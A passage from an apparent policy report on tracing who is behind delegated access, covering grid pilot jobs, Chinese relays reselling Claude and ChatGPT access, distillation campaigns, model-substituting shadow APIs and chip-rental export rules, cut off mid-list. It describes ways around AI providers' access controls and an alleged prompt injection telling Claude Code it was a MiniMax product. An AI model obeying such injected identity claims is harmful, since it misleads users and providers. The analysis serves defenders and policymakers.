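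In *Pseudonym Systems*, Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues conceded that they could not prevent a user from lending out a credential, such as an online subscription, so they tried to make lending dangerous. Every user has a master key that is valuable elsewhere, for example because it can sign legal documents. If Alice gives Bob what he needs to use her subscription himself, she also gives him her master key, and he could sign a contract in her name. A certification authority first checks Alice's identity and her key, but a dishonest authority could admit users who had nothing to lose by sharing their keys.

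Not everyone has such a valuable key. *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) therefore proposes that a user who lends one credential should lend all of them. Its method, circular encryption, links the user's secrets so that anyone who has one can recover the others. This slows account setup, which takes each side about 200 exponentiations (the main slow calculation in such systems), compared with about 22 to prove possession of a credential in the basic version. The threat is serious for somebody who uses the same system for a bank, a doctor and an employer, but it matters little to someone who joined only to resell one subscription.

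Neither scheme stops Alice from forwarding Bob's requests. To use a credential, she gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she has the right secrets without revealing them. Whenever Bob has a request, she can give the proof herself, send his request to Carol and return the answer. Bob never needs her secrets, so she does not risk her other credentials. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also included an optional way for a trusted party to identify the user behind an illegal transaction, but here it would identify Alice rather than Bob.

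Trusted hardware also weakens the threat in these schemes. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Complete Knowledge* that such hardware can let somebody use a secret under certain conditions without learning it. Alice could then put her secrets in a chip that lets Bob use her subscription and nothing else.

A possible defence is a "proof of complete knowledge". *DAO Decentralization* (2023) explains that this proves an eavesdropper has seen, or could have seen, the whole private key. A wallet that rents out a key under hardware rules can't safely give such a proof, because anyone who had the whole key could ignore the rules. If Carol demanded the proof, Alice would again have to risk the whole key to lend it. But a key that can never leave its chip would fail this test, so Carol could not also insist on keys that are locked in hardware. Alice could also pass the test with a key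 that only she knew, then keep sending Bob's requests herself.

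## Pilot jobs in scientific grid computing

Particle physicists have long worked under a rule much like Horton's, in which an intermediary that hides its users answers for what they do. Data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, go to computing centres around the world, which together form the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG). A talk at the TNC25 networking conference, *Token based authorisation* (2025), put its size at 147 sites in 42 countries, with more than two million jobs a day. (A job is a program that somebody sends to run on a site's machines.)

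Commercial relays also hide their customers, as the next section describes. Grid sites knew that the intermediaries were hiding users, and they argued for years about whether to allow it. The sites also ran exercises to see if anyone could still find the person behind a job.

### Proxy certificates and virtual organisations

From the early 2000s, physicists identified themselves to the grid with X.509 certificates, in which a certification authority states that a public key belongs to a named person. A job may run for days on a distant machine and need to fetch files in its owner's name, but sending the owner's long-term private key with it would be unsafe.

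The solution was a proxy certificate. The owner's software generates a new key pair and uses the owner's long-term key to sign a short-lived certificate for it. The job carries the new certificate and private key, and the site can follow the signatures back to the owner and the certification authority. Anyone who copies both from the machine can act as the owner until the proxy expires, so a proxy is not much safer than a bearer token. Doidge (2024), in *Early recommendations from the Token Trust and Traceability WG*, called proxies "all access passes". They typically last between half a day and eight days and cover almost everything the owner may do.

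A site cannot know thousands of physicists individually, so it relies on virtual organisations (VOs), which are research collaborations that vouch for their members. Under the grid's *VO Operations Policy*, each VO must take reasonable measures to keep its membership records correct and must say where to report problems. *gLExec*, by Groep, Koeroo and Venekamp, explains that a proxy can also contain a VO-signed statement of the user's membership. A site that received such a proxy therefore learned both who the user was and which collaboration they belonged to. It ran the job under a separate local account, and the operating system kept different users' jobs apart.

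### How a pilot hides its users

With hundreds of sites to choose from, most users did not want to pick one themselves. The collaborations began to send pilot jobs, which reserve a machine first and fetch the real work later:

1. The collaboration submits pilots to many sites under its own credential.
2. When a site gives a pilot a machine, the pilot checks that the machine works and asks the collaboration's central queue for a job.
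3. The pilot runs that job, then fetches another, which may belong to a different user.

This lets the collaboration set priorities among its members across all the sites, and if a machine is broken, a pilot fails rather than a user's analysis. The collaboration corresponds to the reseller R in the earlier example, and the site corresponds to the provider P.

When a pilot job arrives, the site sees only the pilot's identity. Sfiligoi, Koeroo and colleagues pointed out in *Addressing the Pilot security problem with gLExec* (2007) that a site therefore had to admit all of a collaboration's users or none, and could not account for what each one used.

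Users' programs also run on the site's machine under the same local account as the pilot, so a malicious user could read other users' files, steal the pilot's credential to run more work, or tamper with the logs an investigator would later need. A relay for an AI model does not usually create this danger.

### Switching to the user's identity

Groep and colleagues wrote gLExec to restore the site's control over individual users. The site installs this small program on every machine. Before starting a user's job, the pilot passes gLExec the job and the user's own proxy certificate. gLExec checks the proxy, then checks with the site's authorization service that the user is allowed to run. If so, gLExec switches to a local account for that user and starts the job there. The site can record the user's name and ban that user alone, and the job can no longer interfere with the pilot.

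But nothing can force a pilot to call gLExec. Groep and colleagues describe its use as cooperative, since a pilot could skip the call or ignore a refusal. They say the site could discover this afterwards from its own logs. Sfiligoi, Bradley and colleagues (2012) acknowledged in *glideinWMS experience with glexec* that a pilot could also present one user's proxy with another user's program. The proxy would be genuine, but gLExec would log the wrong person. The user's signature covers the proxy's key and lifetime but not the program, so the site still has to trust the collaboration to match each program with the right user's proxy.

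### The argument over requiring it

WLCG's Management Board endorsed a policy on pilot jobs on 6 November 2007 (Gordon, 2007, *Pilot Jobs + glexec*). Sites that supported the LHC experiments had to accept pilots that carried other people's work, and the pilots had to switch to the real user's identity. The policy would take effect only after experts had reviewed gLExec and the experiments' pilot systems, and gLExec had passed tests with the common job-scheduling software.

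A joint security policy group had already failed to agree on the same requirement. The participants who met at CERN wanted it because of the risk to the pilots and their logs. Those from the Open Science Grid (OSG), an American network of sites, had been unable to consult their sites and doubted how far they could impose such a policy on them. Sites had reason to hesitate because gLExec needs superuser privileges to switch accounts, and running a program with those privileges on every machine is a security risk. Groep and colleagues let each site decide whether to grant them.

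Sfiligoi, Koeroo and colleagues had suggested that a site could hold a pilot's owner responsible for everything a user's job did, unless the pilot called gLExec. This policy would create the same incentive as Horton.

In late 2009 gLExec was still missing from many sites, so WLCG made a three-month exception, until the end of February 2010, that let the experiments run shared pilots without switching identities. During that time, each collaboration was responsible for any problem its jobs caused, and a site could ban the whole collaboration. Sites still had to be able to trace and ban individuals in the long term, but the managers agreed to review how to meet those requirements. In December, according to Chollet (2010) in *MUPJ*, the Management Board asked a technical group for recommendations.

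This was a real transfer of responsibility. European grid policy normally makes the owner of a user's job liable for everything the job does. Under the exception, the intermediary answered for users whom the site could not see, and its own access was at stake. (The penalty was loss of access; the decision did not mention compensation.)

The threat was hard to carry out, however. The security group wrote in its 2007 notes that banning a whole large collaboration is usually impossible because it affects too many users. In the earlier inequality p × L > g, the loss L would have been very large for a collaboration, but the chance p that a site would impose it was small. The rule could still work because the gain g was also small. Hiding its users saved a collaboration some technical trouble but earned it no money.

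### What happened when sites used gLExec

Sfiligoi, Bradley and colleagues ran glideinWMS, a pilot system that many OSG collaborations shared, and reported in 2012 on several years of using gLExec. Of 13 collaborations that sent shared pilots, nine used gLExec wherever it was available, and two used it only at the one site that required it. None of the collaborations required it themselves. Only about 15% of the sites had a working installation, so most jobs could not have used it to switch identities, whatever the collaborations wanted.

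Where sites had installed gLExec, it usually worked. In one week in May 2012, a major collaboration sent 30,000 pilots, and fewer than 200 failed the gLExec test. The more instructive problems came from checking each user separately:

- A pilot had to call gLExec again whenever it wanted to manage or stop the job, and the site authorized each call independently. If the site banned a user in the middle of a job, the pilot could lose control of that job.
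- If a user cancelled a large number of jobs, all the pilots called gLExec within milliseconds of each other and could overload the site's authorization service.
- When a site refused a user, the pilot gave up the job and asked the queue for another. The queue often sent the same job again, because it still had the highest priority.

The developers fixed or eased most of these problems, but they could not help collaborations whose users had no certificates, because gLExec uses a user's certificate to determine which account to switch to.

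### Tracing jobs without user certificates

Certificates were a nuisance to obtain and renew, and small collaborations especially wanted to do without them. In *Assessing Traceability of User Jobs in Absence of End User Certificates*, Padmanabhan, Altunay and Hill (2014) noted that almost all of a collaboration's users need the same access. A site therefore needs users' names mainly to hold someone accountable after a job runs, rather than to decide whether to run it. The researchers asked whether glideinWMS's existing logs would be enough for this.

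They had jobs run without user certificates, picked a harmless one at random, and labelled it malicious. The operators then had to find its owner, along with any other jobs and machines the same person had used. They tried this with jobs that were still running and with jobs that had finished. The search went as follows:

1. The site's administrator notes the suspicious program's process number, the machine and the time.
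2. The administrator looks for that process number in the pilots' logs. These show which pilot started the program and which account on the collaboration's server submitted it.
3. From its own authentication logs, the site finds the pilot's certificate and therefore the collaboration.
4. The collaboration's operator looks up the job and the account, then checks the login records to see who was using the account.

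If the pilot has finished, its logs are no longer on the site's machine. They go back to the "factory", the service that sends out pilots, and its operator has to search them. The trace thus depends on three separate organisations keeping their records:

| Who keeps it | What it shows | Minimum time to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site | which collaboration's pilot ran, where and when | 30 days, preferably 90 |
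| Factory | which user job each finished pilot ran | 30 days, preferably 90 |
| Collaboration, job records | which account submitted a job, and where it ran | 7 days, or 30 for the most important logs |
| Collaboration, login records | who logged in to that account | 30 days, preferably 90 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that they could trace jobs as well without user certificates as with them, but their exercises revealed weaknesses. The collaboration's job history was by default so small that a busy server would probably overwrite it before anyone needed it. The software's developers fixed this in a new release. If a site had not recorded the process number, the search could end with several users instead of one. When a site interrupted a job and the job restarted elsewhere, the history lost the first location, so somebody had to find it by hand in another log.

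Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory where Altunay and Hill worked, accepted the recommendations and stopped requiring user certificates from the collaborations in the study. The collaborations' use of Fermilab's spare computers then rose sharply.

The result is encouraging but narrow. The paper does not report how many jobs the operators traced, and the jobs belonged to people who were not trying to hide. Users typically logged in to the collaboration's server with a password, so a stolen password would have led the operators to its owner rather than to the thief. The comparison was also with pilots that carried user certificates, and gLExec's developers knew that such a certificate may not belong to the person whose program is running.

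Padmanabhan and colleagues made clear that the site can no longer block one malicious user, because nothing in a pilot's credential distinguishes that user from the others. Only the collaboration can block an individual user, and if it fails to, the site's only defence is to block everyone in the collaboration.

### Dividing the trace between site and collaboration

gLExec did two jobs at once, since it kept users apart and also told the site who they were. Collier, Brillault and Bockelmann, in *Developing the Traceability Model to meet the Requirements*, argued for separating them. A container, which is a closed-off environment within an operating system, can keep a user's program away from the pilot without anyone knowing the user's name. As for names, the sites already had to trust the collaboration to match each user with the right job. gLExec was complex to run, and Collier and colleagues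 thought the collaborations' own logs could do the tracing instead.

WLCG adopted this approach. By 2018 all the collaborations had chosen Singularity, a program for running containers, to replace the isolation that gLExec had provided. WLCG's Traceability and Isolation Working Group recommended dividing the work of tracing between the site and the collaboration. If someone reports an attack from a grid machine, the site must be able to use the time and the machine's address to work out which collaboration's job was responsible. The collaboration must then be able to identify the user and list the other pilots that ran that user's work.

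The collaboration must also suspend the user within a set time. If it is late, the site may suspend the whole collaboration, and WLCG must not penalise the site for doing so. That protection makes the old threat a little more credible, though the physicists would still lose access to the computers.

The working group based the division partly on a 2017 exercise in which the collaborations supplied enough information to cover much of what the sites previously had to trace. However, WLCG minutes on a traceability challenge record that every collaboration answered, some after delays, but the organisers could not verify whether any of them had named the right job. A site has only its own part of the records, so it cannot confirm that a collaboration's answer is true.

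Later exercises went worse. *Traceability Update* (Brillault, 2019) describes one that covered all the sites of a single collaboration. The exercise found wrong contact details and missing procedures, and the collaboration had not kept its logs long enough. In another, run jointly by the European and American grids, neither the sites nor the collaboration could identify the malicious jobs. The collaborations' earlier self-assessments had missed these problems. Brillault proposed a simpler test, with one malicious job planted for each collaboration. The organisers could check the answer because they would know who had submitted the job.

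### WLCG's capability tokens

WLCG is now replacing proxy certificates with signed tokens, which the collaboration issues itself. The first version of the token format is a profile of the OAuth standards (WLCG, 2019). A token might contain the permission `storage.read:/protected`, which lets the holder read files in one directory, or `compute.create`, which lets the holder submit jobs.

| | Proxy certificate | WLCG access token |
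| --- | --- | --- |
| Who vouches for the user | a certification authority, and the collaboration for membership | the collaboration |
| What it allows | nearly everything its owner may do | the actions it lists |
| How it identifies the user | by name | by an identifier that should not reveal the name |
| Lifetime | typically half a day to eight days | 20 minutes recommended, 6 hours at most |
| Revocation | possible, through the owner's certificate | none; it has to expire |

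The tokens are bearer tokens and, as is usual in OAuth, only the issuer can provide a narrower one. The site can check a token with the collaboration's public key and must accept the collaboration's decision about what each member may do.

Computing permissions are much broader than storage permissions. They apply to all of the collaboration's jobs at a site, so someone with a `compute.cancel` token could delete a colleague's jobs. According to *Introduction to token-based AuthN/Z with OAuth/OpenID Connect and INDIGO IAM* (Ceccanti, 2021), only members of a "pilots" group could get these permissions from WLCG's own token service. A site that accepts such a token still learns only which collaboration sent the pilot, and has to ask that collaboration whose work the pilot is running.

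When a token does belong to an individual, the identifier lets the site suspend that person without learning a name, much as OpenAI's safety identifiers let it block one user of an application. The collaboration must never reassign an identifier to somebody else. Doidge says the issuer has to "fill in the blanks" when a site reports an incident, and that banning a user now begins with the issuer too. According to notes from WLCG's authorization group, a site cannot use an expired token to look up its owner, and one person can have several identifiers, which may change. If the collaboration has not kept the old identifiers, it cannot trace the tokens that carried them to their owners.

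Doidge's working group on token trust has since scored the risks. In *Results from the Token Usage Risk Assessment* (Doidge, 2026), each threat gets a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, and the risk is the product of the two:

| Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized work through pilots | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Poor or missing logs | 3 | 2 | 6 |
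| Ordinary users' job submission | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Privileged users' job submission | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The group's members agreed on these numbers over 17 meetings, starting from blind votes, so the numbers are expert judgements, not incident counts. The low likelihood for poor logs is surprising after the 2019 exercises, although that category covers only the logs of token use at a service. The high score for privileged users fits the design better, since a few people hold tokens that cover a whole collaboration's work.

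In August 2026, the Token Trust and Traceability WG was still drafting a policy on which token issuers sites should trust, according to its meeting minutes. One worry was that sites might find issuers through wiki pages that somebody could tamper with. A site that trusts the wrong issuer has nobody to ask about the user.

### What commercial AI access lacks

A model provider could copy the grid's token format and its division of the logs in a few months, but the surrounding conditions would be harder to reproduce. A grid site knows which collaboration it is dealing with. A small reseller of model access can close down after an incident and return the next week under another name, with a new account and payment card, which a collaboration of thousands of physicists cannot do.

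Sites and collaborations on the grid also need each other for many years. Padmanabhan and colleagues observed that collaborations are highly motivated to find and ban misbehaving users because they want to keep their access. Collaborations have little reason to protect such users, since the site supports their research and is willing to serve all their members. A reseller, however, like Alice in the Horton example, may lose income when it names a customer.

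Grid sites and collaborations share security teams, rules on how long to keep logs, and deadlines for suspending users. P could write similar requirements into its contract with R, but the contract would not bind S or C.

In 2007 the grid's security group also thought anonymous use might be acceptable if people could only supply input, not run their own code. A customer who sends prompts to a model fits that description. But the group was concerned with protecting the grid, and a model's answers can help someone do harm elsewhere, so a provider may still need to know who sent the prompt.

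A provider that wants to rely on its resellers' records could at least use Brillault's test. It would open an account with one of R's customers under a name it controls, send a harmless request, and ask R who sent it. The provider would already know the correct answer, unlike WLCG's organisers when they received the collaborations' answers.

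## Resale of access to frontier models and AI chips

Anthropic and OpenAI bar people in China from using their models, so many Chinese developers buy access from relays, which forward their requests through accounts registered abroad. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of a Beijing office building who sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Resellers like these advertise openly on sites such as GitHub and Taobao and take payment in yuan. Unlike the grid's collaborations, relays have no agreement with the AI companies to keep logs or suspend users, and they would lose their business if they revealed where their customers were.

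Chinese developers call a relay a "transfer station". Its operator gathers a pool of accounts with the AI companies and issues its own keys, which work only at the relay. When a customer sends a request with one of these keys, the relay forwards the request using a pooled account's credentials. In the earlier example, R would hold many accounts with P under different names, and S would have a key that appears nowhere in P's records.

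Access through a relay can cost as little as 10% of the official price, according to an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*. Relays keep prices low by using stolen credentials, passing off one model as another, and selling their customers' prompts and answers as training data. The programmer Willison (2026) mentions other sources of cheap access, including free trials, stolen credit cards and companies' unprotected support chatbots. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes businesses that specialise in acquiring accounts in bulk, reselling unused quotas or creating false identities.

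### A scan of the relays

Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and its count later passed 80,000. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the first 10,867 used 457 networks. No hosting provider had more than about 11% of these relays, so no single company could shut the market down. One operator can run many servers, so these counts don't show how many operators there are.

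All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two free programs by the same developer. The newer program can manage users, bill each of them separately and audit their prompts. A relay operator who uses these features therefore has the delegation record that the AI company lacks, showing which customer used which key and when. The operator has good reason to withhold that record from the AI company, and customers have reason to worry about it. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that relay platforms could be exploited to steal accounts and spy on their devices.

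Team Cymru also examined traffic through one cluster of relays in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 of these relays, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1.

The researchers thought that so much uploading could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but they could not read the prompts or answers, so they could not tell what the customers were doing. The ratio of uploads to downloads is weak evidence by itself. Coding tools usually resend the conversation at every step, often with long files, so ordinary programming also uploads far more than it downloads. Someone collecting training data mainly wants the answers, which are downloaded.

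Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies. A company can block an address, but the operator can rent another server. Some operators may also use residential proxies, which send traffic through a household's internet connection. The newer program's web page lists 26 commercial sponsors, seven of which sell such proxies.

### The distillation campaigns

American officials accuse Chinese AI labs of using relays for distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the leading American developers forbid customers from training competing models this way.

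In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese labs of generating a combined 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reported. The accused labs included MiniMax, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Google described a smaller case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account. A programmer with a coding agent could easily make that many requests, so most of the accounts may have looked normal individually. To blame a lab, an investigator has to show that one party was behind many accounts and then identify that party. A shared payment method or network address helps link the accounts, but it may lead only to a relay, whose customers could include several labs and thousands of ordinary programmers.

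In an April memo to federal agencies, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to evade detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made more detailed accusations in a joint September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of text tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

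According to the agencies, the labs spread their requests across several routes so that no single company would see the whole campaign. They used the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, aggregators that obscure information about users, and relays. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The labs also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

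Some of the accusations are specific enough to suggest what kind of evidence the agencies had. For example, MiniMax allegedly used prompt injections to try to convince Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product. Such a prompt is more direct evidence of its author than a network address is, though an outside developer building on MiniMax's software might also write one.

The advisory also gives dates that conflict with two models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The advisory's end date is probably wrong, but the error is a reason to see the underlying evidence before relying on the details.

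Even perfect attribution of requests could miss some distillation. If relays sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data, a lab can get thousands of Claude's answers without sending Claude a prompt. Anthropic could trace each prompt to the person who sent it and would find only ordinary programmers.

### What the customer receives

Relays also hide information from their customers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, audited "shadow APIs". These services use their own credentials to sell access to proprietary models in restricted regions, without disclosing where they send requests. The definition excludes aggregators that disclose this, such as OpenRouter.

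The researchers began with code from papers at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the web addresses of these APIs and found 17 services and 187 research papers that had used them. Four of the services had shut down by the time of writing. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17, and only one had a valid company registration, so a customer who wanted a refund or an investigator who wanted logs would often have had nobody to ask.

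Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on each of three popular services. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends a model selected questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the model the service claimed to provide. In three more, the model matched but its answers differed noticeably from the official version's.

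The researchers tested the tool on six services they set up themselves, three honest and three that substituted another model. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. At that 3% rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain 11 failures. Another test, which checks only whether two sets of answers could come from the same model, missed about 19% of substitutions.

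A failed test does not always mean that the customer got a worse model. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was newer or larger than the model advertised. In two others, services that advertised GPT-5 seemed to be using GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small is very unlikely to do so well. The fingerprint may be wrong in these two cases, or the services may have sent different questions to different models.

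All three services seemed to provide the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from about 84% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced how much the model could reason before answering, to save money.

A relay's records can therefore be wrong about the provider as well as the user. A relay's invoice for a million GPT-5 tokens does not prove that OpenAI received any requests.

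### Finding the user with existing tools

An AI company that suspects a relay has several ways to look for the people behind it.

The simplest approach is to ask the application company for an identifier for each user, as OpenAI does. But a relay can leave the identifiers out, give all its customers the same one, or invent a new one for every request. Even if P made identifiers compulsory, it could not tell real ones from invented ones.

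Identity checks are harder to evade, but they cause honest customers more trouble. ChinaTalk's *How to buy cheap Claude tokens* (2026) describes how American companies added location blocks, phone verification, credit card requirements and finally live biometric checks, and how each control led to a new business that helped people get around it. Some of these businesses collect biometric data from other people. A check can then give P the real name and face of somebody who sold them and has never used the model, which makes attribution worse if P treats that person as the user.

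Payment data has similar limits. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes payment services that accept cryptocurrency without checking identity and then fund an ordinary account with the AI company, so the payment trail ends at the middleman. The company may close the account once it notices abuse, but a new one is cheap. When a relay uses a stolen credit card, the payment data identifies the victim. The most useful records are probably those of customers' payments to the relay over WeChat or Alipay, but an American AI company cannot demand them.

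That leaves traffic patterns, which don't depend on the relay's honesty. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that reach their maximum immediately, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. These signs can identify an account that probably belongs to a relay, but they are much less useful for identifying its customers.

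They also produce false alarms. Suppose P has a million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to relays, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag 9,000 relay accounts and 9,900 innocent ones. If P closes every flagged account, it will close more innocent accounts than relay accounts, and the relays may replace theirs within days.

As a milder response, the agencies suggest that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. This avoids closing innocent accounts, but the 9,900 honest customers would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also write that the distilling labs already run quality checks to detect such measures.

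They also recommend that AI companies, cloud providers and aggregators compare what they see. This makes sense against a lab that spreads its requests over many routes, since each company sees only some of them. But competitors would also learn more about each other's customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

P could also buy access from the relay. It would send a harmless request with a unique phrase, search its logs for the phrase, and find the account the relay had used. This is similar to Brillault's test for the grid, except that P doesn't need the relay's cooperation. Each purchase gives firm evidence about only one account. Against a pool of 24,000 accounts, 1,000 purchases could expose at most 1,000 of them, or about 4%. If the relay had substituted another company's model, the phrase would never reach P.

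### What capability tokens would change

Suppose P replaced its API keys with key-bound tokens like those in Niyikiza's draft, which holders can narrow before passing them on. The effect would depend on how the relay gets its access:

| Source of access | Effect of tying the token to a key | Effect of narrowing the token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen credentials | stops a thief who has copied only the token | limits what a thief can resell |
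| Fraudulent accounts | none | small quotas force the relay to open more accounts |
| Shared subscriptions | stops people from simply sharing a login | limits the group's total use |
| Willing resellers | proves that the reseller's key signed the request | limits what the reseller can sell |

Tokens would help most against credential theft. A relay that finds an API key in public code can use it immediately, but it couldn't use a key-bound token without the private key. A thief who controls the owner's computer could still make it sign requests, but would have to keep control of it for as long as the relay wants access, and the traffic would come from the owner's machine.

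Narrowing the token would limit the damage if the thief did get the private key. A token for 1,000 requests to one model, valid until Friday, is worth little to a relay. But owners would have to narrow their tokens, which Fly.io's customers rarely did. The next section covers whether the owner is legally required to pay for the thief's requests.

Neither measure would stop a relay from using an unprotected support chatbot as free access to the model. The company that runs the chatbot has a valid token, and its software signs every request, including the relay's. This is the confused deputy problem again. A small quota would cap the company's bill, but it might also shut out real customers once the relay had used it up.

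Fraudulent accounts would work much as before, because the fraudster would generate a key pair, P would issue a token for it, and the signatures would be genuine. P could limit the number of exchanges on new accounts until they had some history. With a limit of 100 per account, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's report would have taken 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000, but the limit would also apply to honest new customers. P could also require keys to be stored in attested hardware, so that a relay would need a new device for each account, although that would exclude customers without suitable devices.

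If each token were tied to a key, ten developers sharing one subscription login on ten laptops would have to either register ten keys, which P would see, or send everything through one office computer with one key. In the second case, P would see a single, extremely busy user and would again have to judge traffic patterns.

A willing reseller can forward anything its customers send, and no signature can prevent that (see the Horton section). Signatures would, however, give P better evidence against the reseller, whose key would have signed every request. If the reseller is an established company with a contract, P may be able to use that evidence to make it keep records or name its customers. But when P closes one of 500 accounts held under invented names, the operator loses very little. P could give resellers more to lose by requiring a deposit before it grants a large quota. They would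 then have more reason to declare their customers, but the deposit would also favour large companies over small ones.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies that want to train or run their own models can rent chips abroad. For years, US export controls allowed this even where they restricted sales of the same chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power through grid or cloud computing was not subject to its regulations.

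The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that position considerably, though it still does not regulate the rental itself. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if whoever does so has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country on the rule's list.

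Who needs the licence depends on when the data centre takes on such customers:

| Situation | Who needs a licence |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody is about to send chips to a data centre that will serve such customers | the exporter, or whoever re-exports the chips or transfers them within a country |
| The data centre begins to serve such customers after the chips arrive | its owner or operator, or another party that makes the transfer |
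| The data centre already served them before 19 November 2026 | the data centre, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) if it wants to continue |

There is an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The threshold for a "significant" amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Renting that many at $2 per chip per hour would cost more than $1 million a month. A data centre has far fewer customers of that size than an AI company has API accounts, and can investigate each one more thoroughly.

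The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires "robust due diligence" from data centres and chip exporters. They have to find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking, because US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that a fact is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts.

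The control appears to cover sub-leasing. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia leases 2,000 H100s to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents 1,000 of them to a firm with a Chinese parent. The data centre has no contract with that firm, but the bureau describes the control as applying to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and 1,000 H100s are above the threshold. Morrison Foerster adds that the control covers later changes in use even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale.

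It is harder to determine whether the data centre has the "knowledge" that triggers the licence requirement. It may not if the cloud company lies convincingly about its customer. If the cloud company refuses to answer, that refusal is a warning. Earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security already treated it as a red flag when a cloud company does not or cannot affirm that its users have no headquarters in China. The data centre could protect itself by requiring the cloud company to identify its customers and to impose the same duty on anyone who sub-leases from them.

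A capability token could enforce part of such a contract. The data centre could give the cloud company a token for 2,000 chips and let it derive a narrower token for each customer, tied to that customer's key. The data centre could then count the chips each key was using. But the legal threshold applies to companies from the listed countries, so the data centre also needs to know who owns the company behind each key. The rule appears to add up the chips of all such customers, so two customers with 500 chips each would together exceed the threshold if both had Chinese parent companies, even though each is below it alone.

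The count must also include "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work among themselves as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the government might count them together, and to consider keeping the computing power for customers from the listed countries separate. But a Chinese company that rented 500 H100s at each of two unlinked data centres could stay below the threshold at both, if neither had other customers from the listed countries.

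The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bureau could then regulate renting out chips as well as selling them, but data centres would still have to find out who their customers were. A customer's ownership can also change during a lease. If a Chinese company buys the firm that rents the 1,000 chips, the data centre may need a licence to keep serving the firm, even though its token and key stay the same.

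## When the law treats a message as the key holder's act

If a thief runs up a bill with someone else's key, the provider will usually want the key's owner to pay. Their contract comes first, and many online services make customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. If the contract doesn't settle the matter, electronic commerce law has rules for deciding whose message a request counts as. Lawyers also call this attribution, but they mean a legal conclusion, so a court may treat a request as the key owner's even when everyone agrees that somebody else sent it.

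Suppose C now buys access to P's models directly, with a token tied to C's private key. P has a month of requests validly signed with that key, and C refuses to pay for some of them.

### Agreed procedures and shared keys

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws for countries to enact. Article 13 of its *Model Law on Electronic Commerce* (1996) begins with the easy cases. A message is C's if it was sent by C, by someone with authority to act for C, or by a system that C had programmed to run automatically.

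The article also lets P treat some messages as C's although C never authorised them. There are two grounds for this:

- **An agreed procedure.** C had agreed to a way of checking whether messages were its own, and P applied it properly.
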